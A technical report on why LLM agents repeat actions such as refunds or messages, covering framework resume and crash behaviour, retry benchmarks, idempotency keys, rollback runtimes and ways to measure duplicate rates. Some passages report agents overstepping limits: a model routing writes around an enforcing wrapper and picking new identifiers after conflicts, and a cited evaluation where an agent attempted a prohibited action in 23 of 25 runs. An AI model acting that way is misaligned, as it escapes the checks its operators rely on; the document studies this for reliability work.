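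LangChain documents that code before an interrupt runs again on resume, and warns that side effects in that code can create duplicate records. In the LangChain forum post *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, Anthony reported duplicate log lines on every resume with LangGraph 1.1.2. His team also had work that should happen only once per approval request. They found an internal flag that showed whether a node was resuming, but it was also set during ordinary retries. The person who replied advised against using the flag and called the re-run "the contract".

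Log lines like Anthony's can also repeat when the action does not. If a message such as "issuing refund" is logged before the interrupt and the refund is issued after it, the message appears twice but the refund happens only once. In *Twice execution of agent when using the interrupt*, a thread last active in March 2026, a user found that the node that calls the language model ran a second time after a pause, but by the user's own account, the graph was designed to return to that node. A second run like this may only call the model again, which costs money but sends nothing to a customer. Some reports also turn out to be mistakes in the user's own program. In *Graph execution goes back to a previous node*, a user whose graph kept returning to an earlier node found a fix (pawel-twardziak, 2025).

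### Finished work that runs again after a crash

Unlike a pause, a crash happens at a point the developer didn't choose. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested what five frameworks do after a crash with work that was already finished. The tests used simple programmed steps instead of a language model and recorded the steps' effects in a separate database, so the effects could be counted independently of each framework's own records. The table compares the results with each framework's documentation.

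| Framework | What the documentation promises | What happened to finished work |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Successful steps do not run again | Ran again after a crash, though not after a pause |
| CrewAI 1.15.2, checkpoint feature | Completed work does not run again | Ran again |
| CrewAI 1.15.2, older persistence feature | Nothing either way | Ran again |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2, waiting for an event | Work before the wait may run again | Ran again |
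| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Interrupted runs can resume | Did not run again, because the framework could not resume |

The fifth framework, AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5, repeated nothing when Khan restored a saved state.

The two CrewAI rows differ in whether the repeated step is visible in the framework's own state. In Khan's test, the first step added 1 to a counter, and the second step, which crashed on the first attempt, brought the total to 11. With the older feature, the restarted run loaded the saved 1, ran the first step again, and finished at 12, so a developer could have noticed the error. With the checkpoint feature, the run started from zero, ran both steps, and finished at the correct 11. The first step's effect had still happened twice, but only the outside database showed it. If that step had been the lamp refund, the refund would have been issued twice and CrewAI's saved state would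 still have looked correct. Khan found the same behaviour in every release he tested that had the restore function, up to July 2026.

The timing of the crash also made little difference in LangGraph. One test job saved its progress in five operations, and Khan killed the process after each one in turn. The restarted job repeated finished work in every case except the fifth, when the job was already complete.

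Khan also traced several bug reports in LangGraph's issue tracker:

- Issues 7361 and 6792 described finished work that ran again after a pause in some of the 1.1 releases. Both are fixed in 1.2.9. Khan's evidence for the original fault is the tracker itself, because none of the five versions he ran had it.
- Issue 6663 concerns a person who goes back to an approval request and answers it differently. It was present in all five versions. In 80 runs with two Claude models, the agent ignored the new answer every time and repeated the tool call with the old value. A manager who approved $40 and then corrected it to $35 could thereby cause a second $40 refund.
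- Issue 8039, which Khan filed himself, warned that LangGraph could save two records in the wrong order just before a crash. When he forced each order in turn, recovery was the same both times, so this fault has not been shown to cause duplicates in 1.2.9.

His most striking result involves a single approval that reaches LangGraph twice. A second copy that arrived after the step had finished had no effect. But when two processes answered the same request at about the same time, the effect happened twice in all ten trials. LangGraph doesn't record an approval as used until the approved step is complete, so the request stays open to other processes until then. With 16 processes, one approval produced 16 effects, also in all ten trials. Slower steps leave more time for duplicates. With four processes and a two-second step, all four effects happened even when the approvals arrived up to a second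 apart. Afterwards, LangGraph's state showed the expected single approved action, and the extra effects appeared only in the outside record.

A manager who clicks "approve" twice could trigger this if two servers handle the clicks, though how often that happens is unknown. Khan set up every crash and collision himself and makes no claim about how common any of these faults are. He hadn't released his test code when he published, so others couldn't repeat the tests, and he offers his own software as a fix. The CrewAI and LlamaIndex results match problems that other people had already reported, but Khan found no earlier report of the crash behaviour in LangGraph.

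### Calls that go out twice without a pause or a crash

marcelo7 described a voice assistant that sometimes received the same function name and arguments twice, milliseconds to a few seconds apart, and so created duplicate calendar events (*Multimodal Live API (v1beta) triggers identical tool calls twice in rapid succession*, Google's developer forum). The assistant used a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash from September 2025. The person who answered couldn't reproduce the problem, and the exchange produced no fix.

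The report gives only the calls' names and arguments, not their call numbers, so the cause remains open. A shared number would suggest that Google's interface had delivered one call twice, while different numbers would suggest that the model had generated two calls.

The cause is clearer in *Tool Execution Retries*, a documentation page from Composio, which connects agents to other services. Composio's client library used to resend writes automatically after timeouts, rate limits and server errors, even when they weren't safe to repeat. It stopped doing this in version 0.16.0 for Python and 0.14.0 for TypeScript. Composio tells customers who see duplicate messages to upgrade before they investigate further. These duplicates would have been among the hardest to find in a trace, because the model made only one call for the two messages sent.

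An agent can also repeat an action because it fails to detect that the first attempt succeeded. In *Agent tries to create files twice*, a user of the code editor Cursor posted part of a log from work with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. The agent created a 464-line test file, then said it would create the file "properly" and wrote it again. After the editor reported that nothing had changed, the agent listed the folder and found the file. Writing the same text to the same file is idempotent, so the repetition only added about a minute of waiting. The same sequence with a tool that posts comments would have left two comments.

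Human corrections can have a similar effect. In the LangChain issue *when using human-in-the-loop, i find that the llm recall the same tool*, hopegood described editing the arguments of a proposed tool call before approving it. The model then called the tool again with the original arguments. In the lamp example, a manager might reduce the refund from $40 to $35. The agent, finding that its $40 refund had not happened, might then issue that too, leaving the customer with $75. A search for identical calls would miss this because the amounts differ.

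Other stories can't be traced to a report. In *Every AI Agent Failure I've Debugged in 2026 was an Idempotency Problem*, Schuchardt describes five incidents, including one in which a new customer received the same welcome email 14 times. He doesn't link to a log or issue for any of them, and his explanation for the 14 emails (three retries for each of four triggers) accounts for only 12. The incidents are plausible, but outsiders can't check what caused them.

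### What users do about it

The voice-assistant developer wrote a filter that remembers each function name with its arguments and ignores an identical request within about three seconds. The person who answered on Google's forum recommended the same approach. It works for duplicate calls that arrive almost together, but it would have missed the support agent's second refund, which came 33 seconds after the first. It could also block a second refund that was intended.

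Anthony's team decided to split its nodes so that one does the work that should happen once and a second asks for approval. A resume then restarts only the second. The other suggestion in that thread was to write a marker, such as "verification sent", into the saved state and skip the work if the marker is there. That works only if the framework saves the marker before the node pauses.

LangChain itself recommends using separate nodes and checking for existing records before creating a new one. For jobs that an outside system approves and executes, it also describes a more careful arrangement, in which one node submits the job and saves its number, and a separate node then pauses. When someone resumes the agent, it looks up the job by that number and, if approval is still pending, waits again without submitting anything. After a long pause, the agent should also recheck the price, stock or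 policy before it acts, since these may have changed.

Teams also have simpler options. The table shows how each would affect a second refund or message, and what records would remain for counting duplicates later.

| Workaround | What becomes of the second action | What remains to count |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off automatic retries | The library does not send it, though the model still might | A timeout, and perhaps an unpaid customer |
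| Turn off parallel tool calls | The model sees the first result before it can call again | Nothing |
| Tell the model to call the tool only once | The model may decide against it | Nothing |
| Allow one refund call per run | The harness blocks it, even if the first request never arrived | A blocked call |
| Ignore identical calls within a few seconds | The filter drops it | Nothing, unless the filter keeps a log |
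| Keep a table of completed actions | The harness skips it, if the first confirmation arrived | A skipped step |
| Add a uniqueness rule to the receiving database | The database rejects it | An error in the database's log |
| Have the agent write drafts | It waits in a folder until someone deletes it | A missing draft |
| Require human approval | The reviewer rejects it, if they recognise it as a repeat | A rejection, often without a reason |

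Most of these measures reduce harm, but they also make it harder to see how often an agent repeats actions. Suppose an agent tries to issue 50 duplicate refunds in a month, and a uniqueness rule stops 49 of them. The team records one incident. That is the correct count of duplicate payments, but it is a poor guide to how the agent would behave with a tool that has no such rule, such as an email service the team might later move it to.

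Other workarounds can replace duplicate actions with missing ones. If an agent is limited to one refund call per run and that call is lost, the customer receives nothing, and support staff file the complaint under missing refunds, where a search for duplicates would not find it. Human review also leaves duplicates unrecorded, because a reviewer who prevents an incident by deleting the second of two identical drafts will rarely report it.

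A workaround such as the voice-assistant developer's filter also gives people less reason to find out whether the model or the interface caused the repeats. Others who wrote similar filters may never have posted about the problem.

### What can be learned from issue reports

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) gathered a larger collection of reports than the handful above in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*. They divided 467 issues and pull requests (proposed code changes) from 229 GitHub projects into 1,196 separate failures, then classified each by type, stage of the work, and where they judged the responsibility mainly lay.

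Most of the failures (77.3%) arose while the agent was carrying out its task, rather than while it was interpreting the goal, planning or writing the final answer. The most common type was failure of an external interface or tool (26.3%), followed by the agent's misuse of a tool (14.9%). Of all the failures, 51.7% were attributed to the agent and 47.5% to something outside it, while the remaining ten (0.8%) were classed as mixed.

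These figures don't include a share for duplicate effects, and the categories make it hard to infer one. The double refund could count as a failure of the payment service, which lost the response. It could also count as a self-regulation failure by the agent, a category that includes retrying repeatedly without using the error received. Or it could count as mixed, since neither failure would have done any harm alone. Two careful annotators could easily disagree, and when two people classified 150 of the failures, they agreed only moderately well on the type (a kappa of 0.65).

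The researchers' searches may also have missed duplicates. Their listed terms include "loop", "timeout" and "crash", but not "duplicate" or "twice". Nearly all the searches ended in May 2025 and the last in August 2025, before most of the reports discussed here.

The same study also provides good evidence that the proportions depend on the source of the failures. When Li and colleagues applied their categories to 397 failures described in research papers, external interfaces and tools accounted for 2.8%, against 26.3% on GitHub. Only 30.7% of the failures in papers arose while the agent was carrying out its task. Agents in research papers may fail differently, or the gap may exist because developers are more likely to open an issue about a broken connection than about a poor plan. The study can't separate these explanations. GitHub issues also omit duplicate actions that nobody notices.

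Most importantly, issue reports don't show how often agents repeat actions. Suppose a framework's tracker receives 20 reports of duplicate messages in a year in which its users' agents complete a million jobs. If users report one duplicate in ten, there were 200 duplicates, or one in every 5,000 jobs. If they report only one in a thousand, there were 20,000, or one in every 50 jobs. The tracker contains the same 20 reports in both cases, and usually nobody outside the users' companies knows how many jobs there were.

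For the same reason, the number of reports doesn't show which frameworks repeat actions most often. LangGraph appears most often in the reports above, but it has an active public forum and documentation that describes the problem, and Khan tested it in more depth than the other four. A framework whose users build agents privately and fix duplicates themselves would appear in far fewer reports.

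## Which remedies prevent repeated actions

Client libraries commonly resend a failed request automatically. This does little harm for reads, but for writes it was the worst remedy Li tested in LIMBO. Li tested four models under eight kinds of fault and changed only the prompt or the software around the tools. The table shows exactly-once success, which is the percentage of episodes with a fault in which the agent completed the task and duplicated nothing.

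| Remedy | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 77 | 74 | 59 |
| Automatic retries after timeouts, server errors and rate limits | 51 | 51 | 51 | 48 |
| Automatic retries only after errors 429 and 503 | 80 | 77 | 74 | 59 |
| A request to reflect after each error | 78 | 77 | 71 | 58 |
| Reliability rules in the prompt | 78 | 77 | 77 | 67 |
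| A forced check before an identical retry | 78 | 77 | 73 | 62 |
| A guard that combines checks, keys and warnings | 76 | 77 | 76 | 76 |

### Automatic retries and advice in the prompt

Automatic retries lowered the average from 72% to 50%. They also nearly erased the differences between the models, because the models had no chance to check first.

The retries looked like an improvement by other measures. The agents still completed nearly every task, while the average episode fell from 1.7 to 0.7 simulated minutes and used about 30% fewer tokens. A team that tracked only speed, token use and completed tasks would have kept the retries on.

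Retrying only after a rate limit error (429) or a "service unavailable" error (503) did no harm, because in LIMBO both errors mean that the request did not execute. A team would have to confirm that this is also true of its own services.

The reliability rules in the prompt stated that a timeout does not mean failure. They required the agent to check before repeating an action, allow for any documented lag, reuse the same key on a retry, and never repeat an irreversible action without confirmation that the first attempt had failed. The weakest model gained eight percentage points with these rules and Gemini gained three. The two strongest models gained nothing, probably because they already checked. The prompt for all four models also included the request to perform each action exactly once, so the rules might help more in a prompt without that request. The general request to reflect on errors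 helped none of the models.

### Checking before a retry

Software can also force the check. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana put a wrapper around an agent's tools. When a response leaves the outcome of a write unclear, the wrapper waits briefly and runs a query written for that task. It resends the write with the same idempotency key only if the query shows that the first attempt had no effect.

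The experiment used one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and two tasks. In one task, the agent activates a customer's account and sends a welcome message, and in the other, it records an invoice. The simulated tools sometimes timed out, showed old data or completed only part of a write. The probability of a timeout was 5%, 20% and 35% at the three fault levels. Each figure below comes from 25 runs.

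| Task | Fault level | Runs with a duplicate, no wrapper | Runs with a duplicate, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% |
| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% |

These are large reductions, though two of the six narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The comparison also favors the wrapper, because the prompt for the unwrapped agent told it to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The experiment therefore shows that checking beats a deliberately careless policy, but not how much a wrapper adds to a model that may check by itself. When Li rebuilt the forced check for LIMBO, it added three points for the weakest model and nothing for the others.

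Mansoor and colleagues also tested a version that checked but never resent anything. In a separate run of the customer task, it succeeded about 80% of the time and produced duplicates in 20% of runs. The full wrapper succeeded about 72% of the time, with duplicates in 28%. The difference is small, but it suggests that most of the benefit came from preventing retries. A retry can repair a real failure, but it can also hit a new fault or follow a check that returned old data.

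In addition to the forced check, Li's guard attaches keys where a service accepts them, checks again after any documented lag, blocks a repeat that nobody can verify, and reports unknown outcomes to the model. With the guard, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash matched the much stronger models.

Under late commits, the guard raised GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate from 50% to 71%. With the guard, the model asked the human operator less often (3% of episodes, down from 12%) and more often checked and then resent the request (88%, up from 59%). Li attributes this to the guard's message to the model, which said that the guard would check before any identical retry. The model apparently relied on that check, but it could not detect a request in progress any better than the model's own check could. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Li removed the message only in a test with the two models that the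 guard helped most, where the duplicate rate stayed at 36%.

### Why checking alone cannot be enough

Better checks would not have solved GPT-6 Sol's problem. Li's proof that checking alone can't rule out duplicates under late commits shows why.

Suppose the $40 refund has no key and the request times out at t₀. In world A, the network lost the request and it will never execute. In world B, the request is still in progress and will execute at t₀ + δ. Let λ be the lag before a query shows a new refund. The agent can follow any policy that depends only on what it observes and always completes the refund in world A within some time T of the timeout.

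1. In world A, the customer gets the money only if the agent sends the refund again. The agent therefore resends it by t₀ + T at the latest.
2. In world B, no query shows the original refund before t₀ + δ + λ. Until then, every query returns the same answer as in world A.
3. Suppose δ is greater than T + λ. By the time the agent resends in world A, it has seen nothing that would distinguish the two worlds, so it resends in world B as well.
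4. The original request executes at t₀ + δ, and the customer has received $80.

Increasing T, the longest the agent waits, doesn't help if a request takes longer than that. For example, an agent that waits up to an hour still fails if the request takes two hours.

The proof assumes that the agent always finishes the job in world A. An agent can avoid a duplicate refund if it sometimes leaves the refund unresolved, or if it asks someone who can see the payment service's queue. If the service guarantees that no request stays in progress for longer than Δ, the agent can also wait until t₀ + Δ + λ, check once, and then act safely. According to Li, few services document such a limit.

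Li also measured what perfect checks would achieve. Software with access to the true current state of every service, without lag, raised average exactly-once success only to 80%, because the current state does not include a refund that hasn't happened yet. Adding access to requests in progress raised success to 87%, but the software still produced duplicates in 105 episodes, and 95% of these involved redelivery of a write without a key.

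### The price of waiting

If no documented limit exists on how long a request can take to take effect, an agent can assume one and wait. Li tested this with software that intercepted any identical retry, waited until a set time after the original request plus the documented lag, and then checked whether the original had taken effect. Every episode contained a late commit. In one version, the original request always took effect after 90 seconds. In the other, the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, and half of the requests took effect within about six minutes.

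The table gives exactly-once success and the average simulated time per episode.

| Policy | Delay of 90 seconds | Delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 39%, 2.9 min | 34%, 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute | 43%, 3.2 min | 42%, 2.9 min |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99%, 3.8 min | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99%, 6.2 min | 67%, 6.1 min |
| Wait 15 minutes | Not tested | 71%, 14.3 min |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84%, 49.9 min |
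| Keys on every write, with the guard | 93%, 1.5 min | 94%, 1.5 min |

When the delay was short and known, a two-minute wait beat the keys and added less than a minute to the average episode. With unpredictable delays, an hour's wait reached only 84%, compared with 94% for keys and a guard that attaches them. An hour was longer than the delay in 82% of cases. In the rest, the agent avoided a duplicate only if it never resent the write.

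These times apply only to episodes with a late commit. A company might well accept an hour's delay on a refund if late commits are rare and nobody is waiting for the result, but it is unlikely to accept one on an urgent software fix. The exact success rates also depend on the range of delays Li chose.

### Idempotency keys on every write

With an idempotency key, an agent can retry an action without knowing whether its earlier attempt executed. The service executes at most one attempt per key, and resending the request with the same key until a confirmation arrives ensures that at least one executes. For a batch of rows, the service must also continue where an interrupted attempt stopped.

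In LIMBO's normal setup, most writes don't accept an idempotency key. Li let every non-idempotent write accept one and added a description of the option to each tool. With no other help, the agents attached a key in 98% of episodes with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

| Fault | Normal tools | Keys on every write | Keys on every write, with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
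| Lost acknowledgement | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Misleading server error | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Half-finished batch | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The remaining duplicates came from how agents used the keys. Across the tests with late commits and keys available on every write, agents retried a write with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries produced a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of them produced a duplicate. In two other retries, the agent made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates.

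The guard attached keys automatically but still left 7% under late commits. The published description suggests this may happen when the model writes its own key on the retry, which doesn't match the key the guard added to the first attempt. Li recommends that the harness assign one key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies.

The choice of harness otherwise made little difference. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the duplicate rate was 35% to 37% across the four harnesses with the normal tools, and 0% in all four with keys on every write, even without the guard. However, Li gave all the harnesses the same instructions and limited them to LIMBO's tools where possible, which removed some of their usual differences.

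For faults that a prompt check can resolve, Li estimated that the choice of language model accounted for 53% of the variation in duplicates that a statistical model could explain, and the tool contract for 30%. For late commits and redelivery, the contract accounted for 81% and the language model for 8%. A better language model can therefore help a lot if a company's main problem is lost acknowledgements, but it will hardly help with redelivery.

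Li's services honoured every key they were documented to accept. Real services may not, and most of the services that Sah and colleagues simulated in UndoBench did not.

### Who should assign the key

On their own, LIMBO's results suggest leaving the keys to the model, but other studies are less encouraging. *When to Cross the Rubicon*, a preprint by Mohammadi and colleagues on recovery after a crash, found regenerated keys in 29 of 66 recoveries, according to Trofimov and Novikov's November study. In RetryBench, a misleading description of a second key led one model to abandon the original.

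Trofimov and Novikov also ran a small pilot of their own on 17 recorded AppWorld episodes in which a block of code had failed partway. They replayed each episode up to the failure and let gpt-oss-20b continue. The model had to make its writes through a wrapper and give each one an identifier, which worked like an idempotency key. The number of episodes in which the model went on to do harm hardly changed:

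| Setup | Episodes | Episodes with a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | 17 | 6 |
| Wrapper records identifiers but blocks nothing | 17 | 6 or 7 |
| Wrapper enforces identifiers | 17 | 5 |
| Same, with identifiers supplied for the failed block's calls | 10 | 4 |
| Wrapper enforces identifiers, and the harness rejects direct calls | 17 | 7 |

Forcing the model to use the wrapper did not reduce harm. In the third setup, 503 of the model's 823 write requests bypassed the wrapper. When the harness rejected such requests, the model moved its writes into the wrapper but gave a repeated operation a new identifier, so the wrapper treated it as new work. In the fourth setup, the wrapper reported a conflict three times because the model had reused an identifier with different details for work that was already complete. Each time, the model picked another identifier and continued.

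The pilot is too small to rule out a moderate benefit. It used one small model and one prompt, and one language model labelled the harm. A second language model relabelled 16 of the continuations, and its labels matched the first's on 11.

Several differences could explain why keys worked so much better in LIMBO than in AppWorld. A LIMBO agent usually retries a single call, and the original call and its key are just above in its history, so it only has to copy the key. In AppWorld the model rewrites a whole block of code and has to work out which new line corresponds to which old one. The failed block had also run before the model began to use the wrapper, and only the fourth setup supplied identifiers for that block's writes. In the other setups the model apparently had no earlier identifier to reuse, much like a LIMBO agent retrying a call it first made without a key. Finally, some of the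 harm in AppWorld was wrong purchases and deletions, which a key does not prevent.

A stronger model would probably do better than gpt-oss-20b, but Trofimov and Novikov consider their result consistent with the findings on stronger models in the Rubicon preprint and RetryBench. Keys that a model supplies therefore seem to work when the retry is a close copy of the first call, but they are less reliable after a crash or a rewrite.

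Alternatively, the runtime can assign the key. This is simple when the runtime itself repeats the work, because it can save the key before it first sends the refund and reuse it when a library resends the request or a restarted job replays the step. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), a fault-injection study of agents' actions, found no repeated effects in the configurations it compared that kept a stable identifier for each action and had a service that enforced it. The experiment could not separate the effect of the identifier from that of the service's check. Some outcomes also stayed unknown without a further step to query the service.

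It is harder when the model writes a new call, because the runtime then has to decide whether this is the old operation or a new one. The obvious clue is the content, although matching on it can also catch writes that the task requires. Trofimov and Novikov tried three definitions of a match on the harmful recoveries in their main sample:

| What must be equal | Harmful writes matched (of 132) | Recoveries with every harmful write matched (of 30) | Required writes also matched |
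|---|---|---|---|
| All arguments except login details | 100 | 14 | 250 |
| The same, ignoring six optional settings | 104 | 16 | 254 |
| Only the target object, quantities and amounts | 118 | 18 | 254 |

The rule would have matched every harmful write in about half of the recoveries. But it also matched required writes in 30 episodes, 23 of which contained no harm, so enforcing it could have broken more runs than it repaired. It did not fully cover any of the six recoveries with wrong changes, because an order for the wrong product is usually the first of its kind. Nobody ran the rule live, and an agent might have changed an argument and tried again after a refusal.

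Looser matching doesn't solve the problem either. The third definition ignores names and streets, so it caught an agent that had saved the same address under several names, but it would also count any two new addresses as the same address.

In the lamp example, it is better to build the idempotency key from the business record. If the support system uses each returned item's ID number, two broken lamps get different keys, and any retry for the same lamp reuses its original key, however the model words the call. The company must decide in advance what counts as one refund, much as a benchmark designer must set the required number of effects. This is harder for open-ended tasks such as emailing customers about a problem, where there is no existing record of how many messages should be sent.

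### Holding actions back and reversing them

Keys don't address the wrong purchases and deletions, or an agent that abandons a job halfway. Two research runtimes from 2026, Cordon and Atomix, hold effects back until it is safe to release them. According to the blog post *Semantic transactions*, Cordon keeps local changes in a provisional set, puts anything visible to outsiders in an outbox, and delays irreversible effects until it can validate the whole task.

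In the shopping example, the lamp, the address and the order would wait in the outbox. When the third line fails, the runtime can discard everything in the outbox, and the corrected block starts from an unchanged cart. The runtime can't hold back an action if the agent needs its result for the next step. For example, the order needs the number of the new address, which a real service assigns only once it has saved the address. Similarly, an agent that negotiates a price has to send an offer before it can learn the reply.

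Releasing an effect from the outbox requires a request, and the response to that request can get lost. Both systems therefore rely on tools that are safe to repeat, so Trofimov and Novikov rate them as only partly protected against duplicates in their September paper. Atomix combines staging with keys and reversals and tracks which actions depend on others, but it does not guarantee that an effect happens exactly once if there is a crash.

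Other systems let actions happen immediately and reverse them if the job fails. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the error seems temporary, then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, it uses the log to reverse completed actions, undoing each one before the earlier actions it depends on. A developer can declare which tool reverses another, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". Otherwise, RAC asks a language model to find a suitable tool.

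In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. RAC ended correctly in two of three runs. SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the whole job in advance, did so in one, and two agents without special recovery software never did. With the stronger GPT-5.4, all four systems failed every run. Three runs per system are too few for firm conclusions.

This approach can leave the double refund in place. As published, RAC's procedure retries after a timeout that looks temporary. If the retry succeeds, RAC returns the result and reverses nothing, so the customer keeps $80. Trofimov and Novikov note that RAC therefore has no protection against duplicates. If RAC finds no way to reverse a tool's action, it also assumes that the tool has no side effects, which is a poor assumption for a tool that sends emails.

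### What tools declare about their writes

To use these remedies, a harness has to know which writes accept a key, which query shows the outcome, and which action reverses another. MCP's four standard annotations indicate whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. None of them identifies a key, a status query or a way to reverse the action.

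Trofimov and Novikov measured how often tools set these fields. In July 2026 they contacted all 9,234 servers with a remote address in the official MCP registry and received lists of tools from 4,838 of them, for a total of 98,291 tools. One publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and set all four fields on every one. Among the remaining tools, 52.8% set at least one field and 30.3% set all four. With that publisher included, the figures are 74.0% and 61.7%.

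The field that marks whether a tool's changes are destructive is set on 65.8% of all tools, but mostly on tools that only read, where it has no meaning. Only 12.9% of the tools could change something and also had the field set.

The census recorded what tools declare but did not call them. A tool can accept an idempotency key as an ordinary argument, or remove duplicates internally, without any sign of this in the four fields. The census also left out the 9,454 servers that run only on a user's own machine. It therefore shows that a harness cannot determine from the standard fields whether a key will work, but it does not show how many tools would accept one.

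Since November 2025, an experimental MCP feature called tasks has filled part of the gap. A tool can answer a long-running request with a durable handle, which the client can use later to check the status. This helps an agent that loses contact partway through a job. But Trofimov and Novikov point out that if the network loses the response containing the handle, the agent is no better off than without tasks. Li proposes three additions to the standard that would cover more cases: a common argument for idempotency keys, a declared status query for every write, and documented limits on how long a request can stay in progress and how long its effect can take to appear.

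## How to estimate the real rate of unintended actions

A company should know how often its agents repeat actions before it pays for a guard or adds idempotency keys to its tools, and it should measure the rate again afterwards to tell whether the fix worked. LIMBO can't provide this rate because Li chose when each fault would occur. Issue trackers can't either, because nobody knows how many jobs the reported problems came from. The company has to count events in its own records, or estimate the count from a sample, and then divide by a total such as the number of jobs.

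### One set of events, several rates

The estimated rate can change more than a thousandfold depending on what you divide by. In an invented example, a company's agents caused 900 duplicate effects in a month.

| Unit | Total in the month | Affected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 5,000,000 | 900 duplicates | 0.018% |
| Write | 1,000,000 | 900 duplicates | 0.09% |
| Write that ended in an error | 2,000 | 600 duplicates | 30% |
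| Task | 250,000 | 500 with a duplicate | 0.2% |
| Customer | 40,000 | 300 with a duplicate | 0.75% |

Only 600 of the duplicates followed an error that the agent saw. The other 300 came from redelivery and from a client library that automatically resent requests, so they don't belong in the third row.

Every rate in the table is correct. The 30% describes how the agents handle uncertainty, and the 0.75% is what a head of customer service would want to know. The rate per tool call is the least useful. If a new model doubles the number of reads from 4 million to 8 million, the rate falls from 0.018% to 0.010%, although there are just as many duplicates. The rate per write has a milder form of the same problem, because each retry adds to the number of writes. Dividing by the number of intended operations avoids this problem.

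Published evaluations differ just as much in the units they use. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 102 evaluations of agents that can overstep their limits and found 17 different units, from a tool call to a minute of running time.

A rate per task also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. Let e be the chance that an attempt ends in the unwanted event, and h the chance that it ends the run for any reason. If both stay constant, the chance of the unwanted event within K attempts is

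F(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

In Bouke's example, an agent has up to ten attempts, and a run ends early if it succeeds or oversteps. If each outcome has a 1% chance per attempt, the agent oversteps in 9.2% of runs. If each has a 10% chance, it oversteps in 44.6%. A benchmark's rate per run therefore doesn't apply to a deployment with a different retry limit.

The log should also record attempts separately from effects. In one evaluation that Bouke cites, the agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. A company whose database rejects duplicates would see a similar gap between attempts and effects. Only 23 of the 102 evaluations even partly distinguish blocked attempts from successful ones.

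Errors in the denominator matter as much as errors in the count. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates harm and exposure (the opportunity for harm) separately, then rates confidence in the result by the less certain of the two estimates.

A rate doesn't measure severity. It counts 900 repeated emails the same as 900 repeated deployments, even though the harm can be very different. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents break a constraint separately from how bad the violations are. It also leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

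### Deciding what was intended

Someone also has to decide how many times each effect should have happened, based on the user's request, the agent's permissions, and whatever the user said afterwards.

A reviewer starts with the request. Ji and colleagues vary their instructions along three attributes from a standard model of access control: the action, the object, and the environment in which the action takes effect. To identify duplicates, the reviewer also needs to know how many times the action should happen. For example, "Refund the broken lamp" means one refund, on this charge, in the live account.

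Permissions are weaker evidence of intent. Permission for a tool to refund up to $200 on any charge doesn't show that anyone wanted a second $40 refund. Even explicit approval can be weak evidence, since users of the coding agent Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

That article describes a classifier that blocks actions the user hasn't authorised. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't permit a mass deletion. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but counted an earlier remark as consent. Human reviewers could make the same mistake, and a simple precaution is to have them note the exact sentence that authorises each write.

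Reviewers should judge whether an action was intended by what the user wanted at the time. Users change their minds, and a refund that a manager regrets the next day was still intended when the agent issued it. A later complaint is useful evidence, but the absence of one isn't, because a customer who receives an extra $40 may never mention it. A later apology or reversal doesn't remove the event from the count. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of real coding sessions, applies this rule to misleading claims by instructing the judge to assess each claim as of the moment the agent made it, whatever it says later.

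Reviewers won't be able to decide some cases. When a second reviewer independently reread the 22 incident reports in Bouke's audit, the two reviewers agreed in only 55% of cases on whether the agent's task had been possible within its limits. In nearly all the disagreements, one reviewer gave a definite answer and the other chose "unknown". Reviewers of refunds need an "unknown" option too, and the company can then report two rates, one that counts the unknown cases as unintended and one that doesn't.

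### Matching the agent's log with the service's records

For refunds, a company can often count instead of sampling, because the payment provider keeps a list.

1. Export every refund for the period from the provider, plus a few days after it to include late commits. Check that the export contains all pages of results.
2. Attribute each refund to an agent's run, a member of staff or another program. This is easy if every request carries the run's number.
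3. Group the refunds by intended operation, for example by returned item, and not by tool call.
4. In each group, compare the number of refunds with the required number.
5. Look into every entry that appears on one side only.

| Agent's log | Provider's record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One confirmed call | One refund | Nothing went wrong |
| One confirmed call | No refund | A false confirmation, or a gap in the export |
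| One call with a timeout | No refund | A lost request, or one still in progress |
| One call with a timeout | One refund | A lost acknowledgement or a late commit |
| One call | Two refunds | A resend by the library, or redelivery |
| No call | One refund | A person or another program issued it, or a crash wiped the log |

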